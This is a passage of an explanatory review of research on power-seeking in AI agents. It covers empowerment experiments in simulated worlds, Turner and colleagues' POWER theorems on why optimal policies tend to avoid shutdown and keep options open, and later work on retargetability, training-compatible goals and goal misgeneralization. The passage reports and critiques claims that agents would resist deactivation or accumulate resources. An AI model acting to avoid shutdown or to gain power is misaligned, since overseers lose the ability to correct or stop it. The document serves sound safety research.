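They then tested worlds too large for the exact calculation, where their evidence consists of example runs. In one world, the agent could pick up a key that opened a door. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent had it, and then highest near the door. In another, lava flowed through a maze, and the agent protected itself by blocking a corridor with a wall. In a physics simulation, the agent learned to escape a predator that reset it to a random position on contact. None of these agents received a reward for getting the key or staying alive. Their behaviour modestly resembles power-seeking, since they acquired a useful tool and avoided losing control.

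In their 2014 experiments, Salge and colleagues gave agents more opportunity to change their surroundings, using a three-dimensional world of blocks loosely based on the computer game Minecraft. An agent could move, pick up a block, place it or destroy it, but could carry only one block at a time. Before each action, it tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 steps in an exact simulation of the world and counted the different locations where it could end up. The count included only the agent's own locations, so rearranging blocks had no value unless it changed where the agent could go.

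Agents with different bodies behaved differently under the same rule. In a world of 3 × 3 × 8 blocks, an agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the material to build staircases. A flying agent removed blocks, which only got in its way. An agent that could neither fly nor climb usually stayed where it was, because it could never get back up after digging down. It still counted the places below as reachable, just as an agent at Hub counts the rooms it never enters. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which an agent can return.

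The researchers also estimated how much empowerment one type of agent would have in a world that another type had altered. The climbing agent's finished world gave the flying and non-climbing agents less empowerment than it gave the climber, and the flying agent's world suited the other two poorly. So an agent maximizing its own empowerment may reshape a shared environment in ways that do not help others, even though it has no aim concerning them.

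In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world in two. Touching the lava killed the agent, leaving it unable to move. The agent usually picked up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It compared only the states one action ahead, but it could still build this bridge because each step towards doing so raised its estimated empowerment.

A third experiment started with lava spreading from one corner. The agents most often built a small island and stood on it, but some dug covered caves, and others stopped the flow with dams and trenches. No agent died in the about 50 trials the researchers observed. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty for touching lava would probably also teach an agent to avoid it, but they argue that such an agent would have no reason to then dig a cave for more room to move. They did not run such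 an agent for comparison.

These experiments provide the clearest early examples of behaviour that resembles power-seeking, because the agents preserved themselves and changed their environment to increase their options. But the agents had an exact model of how the environment would respond to every action, so the experiments do not show whether an agent could learn this behaviour from experience.

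### Balancing without a reward for balance

Tiomkin and colleagues tested whether they could use empowerment to control physical systems. The simplest system was a hanging pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. The controller calculated empowerment over a horizon of only half a second and always chose the action that increased it most. After about 13 seconds the pendulum reached the upright position, where the controller held it with very small forces.

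The same method balanced a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum whose only motor was at the joint between its two links. For the single pendulum, empowerment varied with position and speed in a similar way to the optimal values that a reward for balancing would produce. All three cases used known equations of motion, so this was again planning and not learning.

The upright position has high empowerment because a tiny push there makes a large difference to where the pendulum goes. Hanging straight down is much more stable, yet the controller leaves that position. An agent maximizing empowerment may therefore leave a safe state for one where its actions have more effect. This is a form of control, but it only weakly resembles power-seeking because the agent does not gain resources or protect itself from a threat.

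### Empowerment as an aid to exploration

An intrinsic reward may also help an agent find a goal that its designers have set. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested this in small grid worlds where an agent received a reward only when it completed the whole task. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room.

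Massari and colleagues trained two networks to predict what the agent would sense next, and gave only one of them the agent's action as input. The intrinsic reward was the difference between the networks' errors, so it was larger when the action helped more with the prediction. They needed three simplifying assumptions to relate this reward to one-step empowerment, and they call the agent "empowerment-inspired". They compared it with a curious agent, rewarded for unfamiliar observations, and with a baseline that had no intrinsic reward. They trained each agent ten times in each world, and the table gives the mean number of steps before it succeeded consistently.

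| World | No intrinsic reward | Curiosity | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three connected rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Locked door and key | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Corridor with key and ball | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

A run that never succeeded was counted as taking ten million steps. In the three rooms, the empowerment-inspired agent learned about ten times as fast as the baseline but half as fast as the curious agent. With the locked door, the three agents did not differ statistically significantly. In the corridor, the empowerment-inspired agent was the fastest, but its advantage over the baseline was small (p = 0.041).

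The results are some evidence that a reward like empowerment can help with exploration, at least in some worlds. They provide little evidence about power-seeking, because the agents were also learning to reach a goal and each episode ended when they reached it.

### Training at larger scale

Ji and colleagues (October 2026) trained agents in much larger environments by replacing individual actions with skills. A skill is a policy that reacts to what happens, such as one for kicking a ball in a particular direction. Given the starting state and a later state, a network predicts which skill the agent used. The variational bound still applies with skills in place of actions. A state has high empowerment if the agent can carry out many distinguishable skills from it.

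Ji and colleagues' method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies together. One learns the skills, and the other learns to reach states where those skills have the most varied outcomes. In each practice run, the agent moves to a promising state and then tries a skill from there. Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing empowerment and then spending it. When they trained the two policies separately, the agents no longer reached empowered states reliably.

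The experiments compared SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with LatentGCE, a 2021 method that learns a model of how actions affect the future. In one, a simulated four-legged robot was in a closed arena with a ball. When the reward covered the whole state, including the positions of the robot's joints, the robot trained with SEE moved to the centre, away from the walls, while the robots trained with the older methods barely moved. When the reward covered only the ball's position, the robot trained with SEE went to the ball and learned skills that kicked it in different directions. The robots trained with the older methods did not reach the ball consistently. In another experiment, a simulated gripper trained with SEE learned to stay near a set of cubes that it could knock around.

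The most complex test used Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. The agent observed 1,345 numbers at each step and could take 17 actions, including gathering materials, making tools and fighting. After a billion steps of training, it completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements in each run. According to Ji and colleagues, the best previous result for an agent exploring without external rewards was about 5.5 achievements with the same amount of training.

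The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It also dodged or killed enemies and, early in training, enclosed itself in a house made of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for each step it survived learned to survive but not to craft. The first agent's behaviour looks more like power-seeking than anything in the earlier experiments, because the agent collected resources, used them and protected itself.

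But the researchers' choice of reward explains some of this behaviour. They measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because an agent rewarded for controlling its health might learn skills that lowered it. Rewarding control over the inventory favours gathering and crafting. It doesn't directly reward fighting enemies or building shelter, so those behaviours are stronger evidence that rewarding an agent for control over one thing can lead it to protect itself more generally. However, the pictures of each behaviour come from single training runs, and the paper's main measurements don't show how often the agent built a house.

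Training on empowerment now works for a simulated four-legged robot, a simulated gripper, and an agent in a simple survival game. Mohamed and Rezende worked at Google DeepMind, and Google helped fund the research by Ji and colleagues, so a frontier AI developer has supported work on the method. Both papers describe experiments in simulation, not the training of a commercial model. Researchers have also estimated the empowerment of language-model agents and trained assistants to increase humans' empowerment, but neither involves training an agent to maximize its own empowerment.

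### How training fails

Some failures occur because the agent has not yet learned enough. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent with a poor model may mistake an unexplored area for a noisy one. It then estimates that it would have little control there and stays away, although exploring might reveal more control there than anywhere else. A poorly trained decoder can cause the same problem, because the bound is too low wherever the decoder guesses badly.

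The opposite problem arises in continuous environments, where an agent can obtain a high reward without learning anything useful. Belikov notes that an agent could increase its reward by making its actions larger, unless the designers limit them. Researchers also add noise so that perfectly precise actions do not earn an infinite reward. *C-STEP* (2026), which applies empowerment to the safe control of mobile agents, shows that a small, constant amount of noise does not change which states have the highest empowerment. But noise does not guarantee interesting behaviour. In some versions of SEE, the network learned to recognize skills from very small movements, so the estimated information was high even though the robot did little. Ji and colleagues therefore also measured where the robot went.

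Rewarding each action separately can miss control that depends on several actions together. In Belikov's example, an agent acts twice, choosing 0 or 1 each time, and the final observation is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. If the agent chooses both actions at random, neither action alone gives any information about the next observation, so a one-step reward is zero at both steps. Yet the two actions together fully determine the final observation, which is 1 bit of control. A safe with a two-digit code would pose a similar problem, because entering the first digit has no visible effect.

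Short horizons delay an agent's response to danger. In Salge and colleagues' experiment with spreading lava, the agents hardly reacted until the lava began to cut off places they could reach. They all survived, but a slower response to a faster threat might have been fatal. The one-step rule can also leave an agent stuck when every available action would lower its empowerment, even if a much better state is only a few steps away. Salge and colleagues found that the randomness in their estimates helped agents escape.

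Even an agent that estimates its empowerment accurately may maximize it through dull behaviour that gains it no influence over anything that matters to anyone else. Belikov expects that an agent could spend all its time with an object that has many settings and responds predictably. For example, a dial that the agent can turn to any of 1,000 positions in one step offers almost 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 bits for the drone that can fly in four directions. Two agents could also reward themselves by exchanging arbitrary messages, if each replied predictably.

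Belikov proposes future experiments in which agents have a limited supply of energy and their controls become unreliable when it runs low. The agent would then have to leave the dial regularly to recharge. This untested change would make the agent's behaviour more like power-seeking, because an agent that needs energy to keep its empowerment has a reason to secure a supply.

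## What do the theorems on optimal policies prove?

An agent trained on empowerment seeks control because its designers reward it for control. Turner and colleagues instead proved theorems about agents that might have any reward function. The conditions of these theorems concern only which states in the environment an agent can reach from which others.

### From average optimal value to POWER

We can measure how well an agent could do at a range of goals by averaging the optimal value of a state over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions. Suppose every state in the hub example has its own reward, independent of the others and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent in Off collects the same reward $R(\text{Off})$ at every step, so its optimal value is $R(\text{Off})/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Since $R(\text{Off})$ averages 1/2, the average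 optimal value is 5 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 50 at a discount rate of 0.99.

This average has two faults as a measure of power. It grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient, even though an agent in Off never has any control. It also includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which no choice can change. The definition of POWER corrects both:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

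Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ for the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state. The later rewards have weights $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$, and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onwards, averaged over reward functions, with earlier steps counting for more. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. At Off, POWER is 1/2 whatever the discount rate.

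The formula is undefined at discount rates of 0 and 1, but POWER changes continuously in between, so Turner and colleagues use its limits at those two rates. They also require rewards to be bounded above and below, which guarantees that the average exists.

POWER depends on how often an agent can be in a good state, as well as on whether it can get there. We can picture one of the paper's examples as a robot that can wait at its charger for as long as it likes, or visit a window from which it must return on the next step. If it could stay at either place, its POWER would be 2/3. Because it can be at the window only every other step, its POWER at the charger is

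$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

which falls from 2/3 for a very impatient robot to 7/12 for a very patient one.

If an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent can therefore gain or lose much POWER in one step only if it can't step straight back. The delivery robot may be seeking POWER when it moves towards the middle of its corridor, but only slightly if it is patient, because it can undo every move.

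### POWER in the hub example

At Hub, an optimal agent picks whichever of Hub, X, Y and Z has the highest reward and stays there. The highest of $k$ independent rewards is below $x$ with probability $x^k$, so it averages $k/(k+1)$. Hub therefore has a POWER of 4/5 at every discount rate. Each of the three rooms has a POWER of 1/2, the same as Off.

At Start, the agent has to choose between Off and Hub. If it goes to Off, it collects $R(\text{Off})$ at every step. If it goes to Hub, it collects $R(\text{Hub})$ on the first step, and from then on it can collect $M$, the highest of the four rewards available there. The first step has a weight of $1-\gamma$ and all later steps together have a weight of $\gamma$, so Hub is better when

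$$(1-\gamma)\,R(\text{Hub}) + \gamma M > R(\text{Off})$$

Because $R(\text{Off})$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the probability that it is below some number $w$ in that range is $w$. The probability that going to Hub is optimal is therefore the average of the left-hand side, which is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\gamma) + \frac{4}{5}\gamma$, or $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{10}\gamma$. This is the action's optimality probability, the probability that it is optimal when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. The POWER of Start is the average of whichever side is larger, which is $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{12}(\gamma + \gamma^2)$.

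| Discount rate | POWER at Start | Probability that Hub is optimal | Probability that Off is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.667 (2/3) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.809 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Near 1 | 0.833 (5/6) | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A very impatient agent cares only about the next state, and Off and Hub are equally likely to have the higher reward. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up. It can end up in five places, each equally likely to be the best, and it must go through Hub to reach four of them.

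Going to Hub leaves the agent with more POWER than going to Off (4/5 against 1/2), and for a patient agent it is four times as likely to be optimal. But optimal agents don't usually keep that POWER. For three quarters of reward functions, the best action at Hub is to enter a room, which permanently reduces the agent's POWER from 4/5 to 1/2. An optimal agent is likely to go to Hub because the place it wants is probably on that side.

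### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The figures above depend on the assumption that rewards are independent and uniform, and a different assumption could reverse them. If we were certain that the agent gets a reward of 1 in Off and 0 everywhere else, Off would have a POWER of 1, Hub would have a POWER of 0, and going to Off would be optimal. This raises the question of whether we can call any action generally useful without first deciding which goals are likely.

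Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each reward function with rearranged versions of itself. A permutation keeps the same rewards but changes which states get them. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all the versions that permutations produce. For example, a reward function that pays 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of six members, each paying 1 in a different state. Four of them pay in Hub, X, Y or Z, so an agent at Start does better by going to Hub. Under the one that pays in Off, the agent does better by going to Off. The last pays only at Start, which the agent can't return to, so it favours neither choice.

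An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy the strict inequality as satisfy its reverse. Members for which the two sides are equal don't count. In the example orbit, the members for which Hub is better outnumber those for which it is worse by four to one. To prove that Hub is better for most reward functions, we would have to show that the first group is at least as large as the second in every orbit.

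"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary English, because a tie is enough. A reward function that gives 0 in one state and 1 in the other five has six versions, one for each position of the 0. The version with 0 in Off favours Hub. The version with 0 at Hub favours Off, because an agent going to Hub would spend one step there without reward. The other four favour neither, because the agent can collect 1 at every future step whichever way it goes. Hub and Off are therefore favoured by one version each, which satisfies the definition. Other orbits are much more lopsided. If all six rewards are different, the orbit has 720 members, and with a sufficiently patient agent 576 of them favour Hub and 144 favour Off.

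The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, which represent uncertainty about the agent's goal. The orbit then consists of distributions, and each is counted by which state has more POWER under it, or which action has the higher optimality probability. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Its orbit has only one member, so any comparison that holds for most distributions must hold for this one, except that the two sides may be equal.

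These majority results compare only two things at a time. State A may have less POWER than state B for most distributions in an orbit, and B less than C for most, even if the full order A < B < C does not hold for most, because the two majorities may consist of different distributions.

### Why the larger set of options does not lose

The proof relies on pairing reward functions. For example, if Off gives a reward of 0.9, Hub gives 0.3 and the three rooms each give 0.5, an agent at Start does best by going to Off. Swapping the rewards of Off and Hub makes going to Hub the best action, because the agent can stay there and receive 0.9 at every step, while Off gives only 0.3.

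The swap turns every reward function that favours Off into one that favours Hub, because whatever the agent could collect in Off before the swap, it can collect at Hub afterwards. Making the same swap again restores the original, so no two reward functions turn into the same one. But the swap doesn't turn every reward function that favours Hub into one that favours Off. A function that gives reward only in room X favours Hub both before and after the swap, so more reward functions can favour Hub than Off.

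To use this idea in other environments, we need an exact definition of an option. In the paper, an option is a list of how often the agent visits each state under some policy, with later visits discounted. At a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that stays at Hub makes 10 discounted visits to Hub. An agent that goes from Hub to room X makes 1 discounted visit to Hub and 9 to X. To get an option's value, we multiply the discounted visits to each state by the reward there and add up the results.

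One set of options contains a copy of another if we can swap the labels of some states in pairs so that every option in the smaller set becomes an option in the larger one. An agent in Off has only one option, 10 visits to Off. If we swap the labels Off and Hub, this becomes 10 visits to Hub, which is one of the four options at Hub.

Let $A$ be the smaller set and $B$ the larger one, and let $V_A(\mathcal{D})$ be the average value of the best option in $A$ when the reward function comes from $\mathcal{D}$. Let $\phi\mathcal{D}$ be the same distribution after the swap. Because $B$ contains a relabelled version of everything in $A$, we know that $V_A(\mathcal{D}) \le V_B(\phi\mathcal{D})$ for every distribution. Suppose that some $\mathcal{D}$ favours the smaller set, so that $V_B(\mathcal{D}) < V_A(\mathcal{D})$. Then

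$$V_A(\phi\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; V_B(\mathcal{D}) \;<\; V_A(\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; V_B(\phi\mathcal{D})$$

The last step is the inequality we already had. The first step is the same inequality applied to $\phi\mathcal{D}$, which becomes $\mathcal{D}$ again after a second swap. Comparing the two ends shows that $\phi\mathcal{D}$ favours $B$, the larger set. Every distribution that favours $A$ therefore has its own partner that favours $B$, so no orbit has more distributions favouring $A$ than favouring $B$.

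The copy can leave out dominated options, which are not strictly the best for any reward function. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two rooms never does strictly better by moving back and forth between them forever than by staying in the better one.

### States and actions with more options

Proposition 6.6 applies this argument to the POWER of states. If the options at state $s$ contain a copy of all the undominated options at state $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most bounded distributions, at every discount rate. If $s$ also has an undominated option outside the copy, the reverse claim is false at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, so in at least one orbit, the distributions that give $s$ more POWER outnumber those that give $s'$ more. Hub meets both conditions relative to Off, because the agent at Hub can also enter a room.

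Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, that are available in the same state. Its main condition is that the options after $a$ contain a copy of the options after $a'$. Each of its two conclusions needs one further condition:

- Action $a$ leads to at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most bounded distributions, provided that an agent that takes $a'$ can never return to the state where it made the choice.
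- Action $a$ is at least as likely as $a'$ to be optimal for most distributions, bounded or not, provided that the agent can reach the states that follow $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of these actions or an exact equivalent.

Without the second proviso, a third action might lead to some of the same states, and swapping the rewards would change that action's value too. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. If $a$ also provides an undominated option outside the copy, the reverse claims are false for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. The choice at Start meets all these conditions when $a$ is going to Hub and $a'$ is going to Off, so the preference for Hub does not depend on uniform rewards.

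Turner and colleagues also apply the proposition informally to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase straight away would remove options without adding any, so optimal policies should tend to avoid doing so.

The copy has to match step by step, which is hard to achieve in practice. If we put a corridor between Start and Hub, the agent would need two steps to reach Hub but only one to reach Off. No relabelling could then turn the option of going to Off into an option on Hub's side, so Proposition 6.9 would no longer apply, even though the extra step would make little difference to a patient agent.

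### Where patient agents end up

The remaining results avoid this difficulty by considering agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, which is the case of a discount rate of 1. This average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, so the rewards it collects on the way to its destination make no difference. From Start, the agent can choose among five long-run patterns, spending all its time in Off, at Hub, or in one of the three rooms. Adding a corridor before Hub would not change these options.

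Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns available from the same state. Suppose the first set contains a copy of the second, and no state in either set appears in any undominated pattern outside the two sets that is available from that state. Then, for most distributions, the agent's best pattern is at least as likely to be in the first set as in the second. If the first set also has an undominated pattern outside the copy, the reverse claim is false. In the hub example, the first set consists of Hub and the three rooms, and the second consists of Off.

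Structured environments often contain such copies. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run patterns fall into three similar groups, one for each room. Any two of these groups together contain a copy of the third.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state where the agent could stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in at least one other state, then for most distributions it is at least as likely to do best by following some other long-run pattern as by staying in the first state. If there are three or more states where it could stay forever, the reverse claim is false.

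This corollary concerns staying in a state, and an agent may still pass through it. For example, a robot that is unlikely to stand forever at the exact centre of a room may cross the centre many times. But an agent that enters a terminal state has to stay there, so it can avoid staying only by not entering. If shutdown is a terminal state and the agent could settle in other states instead, average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues give an example from the arcade game Pac-Man, in a position where going left runs the player into a ghost. Going left leads only to a "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

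This argument doesn't assume that shutdown is unpleasant or that the agent wants to survive. In the hub example, a very patient agent has a 1/5 probability of ending up in Off, the same as for room X. Off matters more at Start only because going there rules out the other four endings at once.

The conclusion therefore depends on how many endings count as shutdown. Suppose Off led to ten different switched-off states and the agent could choose among them. Then 10 of its 14 possible endings would involve shutdown, and with independent uniform rewards a very patient agent would choose to be switched off with probability 5/7. To apply the result to a real machine, someone has to justify treating shutdown as one state, or at least as fewer states than the alternatives offer.

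The theorems also show only that the larger set of options gets at least as many votes as the smaller one, not that it wins by four to one, as the hub example may suggest. *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, a reader's notes on this work, mentions the conjecture that the majority grows with the difference in options.

The notes also restate the guarantee for a choice between two actions, which is that at least half of the versions of a distribution put at least half of their probability on reward functions whose optimal policy seeks power. In a small example about avoiding the terminal state, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later raised the guaranteed share of each orbit from half to three quarters.

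Theorem 6.13 is about where an agent ends up, which does not by itself determine the action it should take first. It does at a fork, where each action leads to its own separate set of long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to be average-optimal and to seek more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. Because POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, an action that seeks strictly more POWER at a rate of 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding result for optimality to future work.

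### When more POWER is a detour

These results are not true by definition, even though POWER is an average of optimal values and optimal policies maximize value. Appendix B of the paper gives an example in which the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. When rewards are independent and uniform and the agent is very patient, that action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while the alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

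An invented journey has the same values. A traveller at a junction can walk to an inn or to a station. At the inn, the traveller can stay forever or walk on to the station. Nobody can wait at the station, but trains run from it to two towns, and the traveller stays forever in whichever town they choose. A traveller at the inn can therefore end up in three places, which gives a POWER of 3/4, while a traveller at the station can end up in only two, which gives 2/3.

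The inn is the best of the three places for only a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, one of the towns is best, and a traveller who goes to the inn first arrives there a step late. The delay reduces a very patient traveller's reward per step by almost nothing, but any loss is enough to make going straight to the station optimal. When the inn is best, going there gains the traveller an average of 1/4 at every step from then on. POWER takes the size of these gains and losses into account and is higher at the inn. Optimality probability depends only on how many reward functions make each choice optimal, and is higher for the station. Turner and colleagues compare this difference to the one between a mean and a median.

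The counterexample is consistent with the theorems because they do not cover this kind of fork. Both towns can be reached through either the inn or the station, but every route to a town through the inn is one step longer than the station route it would have to match for the theorems to apply. The inn still has at least as much POWER as the station for most distributions, so an action can generally increase POWER without being generally optimal. Proving that agents tend to seek POWER therefore requires conditions on the environment, and an agent may have no reason to take extra steps to gain more options.

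### Limits of the 2021 results

All these theorems assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, but in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything. The theorems allow randomness, but their proofs require part of one set of options to be an exact copy of another set. If actions succeed with irregular probabilities, the match may be only approximate.

The theorems also apply only to optimal policies, and learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, so a calculation based on optimal policies assumes an ability to win that no real buyer has.

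In their formal version of this example, an agent chooses between two sides, with an enormous number of actions at each step. On the left, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With independent uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the right side has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it can effectively choose between two endings on the left and has only one on the right. An alternative definition replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows, and by this measure the left side gives the agent more power. As the agent learns, its power at the starting point rises from 1/2, when it acts at random, to 3/4, when it can reach three endings, and to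 5/6 if it ever finds all five.

Counting the reward functions in an orbit that make power-seeking optimal gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, but designers don't pick reward functions at random. They try to write good ones, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't account for this. They add that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

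The paper's more alarming statements go beyond its proofs. Turner and colleagues infer from the result on shutdown that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture that, at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. No theorem in the paper establishes this conjecture, because POWER measures what one agent can achieve and the proofs do not model how its actions harm others. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

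## Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

In two later papers, researchers tried to make the theorems apply better to trained agents, which rarely act optimally and whose goals depend on their training. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered only goals consistent with an agent's training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Philosophers have since reworked and criticized the theory.

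### Retargetability

An agent can make many mistakes and still be easy to redirect. If we send a mediocre delivery robot to a different address, it will usually end up somewhere different, even if it takes a bad route. Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability, and they prove that it can produce the same power-seeking tendencies as optimality.

They describe an agent's decision-making as a function $p$. Its input is a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, and its output is the probability that the agent ends up in a given set of outcomes. The function is retargetable from a set $A$ to a set $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ reverses every preference for $A$. That is, for every $\theta$,

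$$p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta) > p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

By the same pairing argument, no orbit then has more versions favouring $A$ than favouring $B$. If $n$ permutations have this effect, and no two of them ever produce the same version, at least $n$ times as many versions favour $B$ as favour $A$. The permuted versions must also be among the parameters we consider possible.

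Suppose an agent at Start in the hub example accepts ending up in any place with a reward of at least 0.5, instead of looking for the best one. It picks at random among the acceptable places, or among all five if none is acceptable. This agent is more likely to end up in Off than elsewhere only if Off is the sole acceptable place. In that case, swapping Off's reward with that of Hub or any of the three rooms makes the other place the sole acceptable one. There are four such swaps, so for any reward function, at least four times as many versions lead the agent away from Off as lead it there.

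The condition covers even agents with no goals. An agent that picks its final place at random avoids Off four times out of five, whatever its parameter is, and Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable. An agent that always goes to Off is not retargetable, because changing its parameter has no effect. The tendency therefore describes where agents end up and does not show that they want anything.

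Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player gets past traps to collect keys, swords and other items. In the example, designers reward an agent for the items it holds at the end. The parameter is the value of each type of item. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth, so it isn't retargetable from staying there to leaving. A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms and find a sword. If it trains an agent to stay in the first room, which contains only a key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values would make the algorithm train an agent that leaves to get the sword.

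Turner and Tadepalli speculate from examples like this that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, because people value algorithms that can train agents for many tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power should become stronger as algorithms improve. But their analysis of the game is only partly formal, and they do not yet know how to apply the theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent only partly observes.

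Retargetability does not always favour survival. Suppose the agent in the game will die unless it moves down first. If the parameter assigns a value to each of the five possible first actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest value, most versions of the parameter lead it to choose another action and die. If the parameter instead assigns values to what the agent could see 1,000 steps later, most versions should lead it to survive, because a living agent could see many more scenes. The prediction therefore depends on whether the agent's goal concerns its actions or their consequences. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that retargetability over actions seems less worrying, although they consider it less useful.

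### Goals that fit the training

An orbit includes goals that training would have corrected. If designers reward a robot for delivering parcels to the right door, training should remove a goal that makes it drop every parcel at the first door. Krakovna and Kramar, researchers at DeepMind, exclude such goals by defining a training-compatible goal set. A reward function belongs to this set if the trained agent's action is the best one according to that function in every state the agent visited during training. They assume that the agent learns a goal from this set and that every goal in the set is equally likely.

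They illustrate the definition with CoinRun, a video game in which designers reward an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit everything the agent has done. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training rewards were correct.

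Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others don't. During training, the agent never visited any of the states it can now reach, including the shutdown state, so rearranging the rewards of these states cannot affect whether a goal fits the training. The theorem also assumes that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect rewards in some other states repeatedly.

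The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent trained elsewhere is placed at Start in the hub example, with Off changed to give its reward only once. The discount rate is 0.9, Off gives a reward of 10, room X gives 1 per step, and the other states give nothing. Counting from the first step after the choice, staying in room X is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, which is less than 10, so the agent goes to Off. If we swap the two rewards, room X is worth 90 and Off is worth 1, so the agent avoids Off. Swapping Off's reward with that of Hub, room Y or room Z has the same effect. Each goal that leads to shutdown therefore has four swapped versions that do not, and at least 4/5 of the goals with a definite preference avoid shutdown. If the agent can revisit $n$ states often enough, the guaranteed share is $n/(n+1)$.

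The guarantee is weaker for an agent that discounts future reward heavily. At a discount rate of 0.5 or below, staying in a room is worth no more than a single reward, because the agent reaches the room a step late. Only the swap with Hub is then certain to work, and the guaranteed share falls to 1/2.

The assumption about negative rewards matters a lot because designers often give an agent a small negative reward at every step so that it will finish quickly. If every state in the example gives a reward of -1 per step, Off gives a total of -1 and every alternative gives -10, so the agent shuts itself down. The proof also assumes that shutdown is new to the agent. If designers had regularly shut it down during training and rewarded it for cooperating, rearranging the rewards could produce goals that no longer fit the training, and the proof would not apply. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions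 as simplifications for later work to relax.

### Turner's later reservations

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argued against treating reward functions as the goals of trained agents. He described reward as a signal that changes a network during training, and argued that the trained network need not aim at it. Turner and Tadepalli include this caution in a footnote. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies it to the power-seeking theorems, and notes that Krakovna and Kramar replace the idealization of optimality with one about training-compatible goals.

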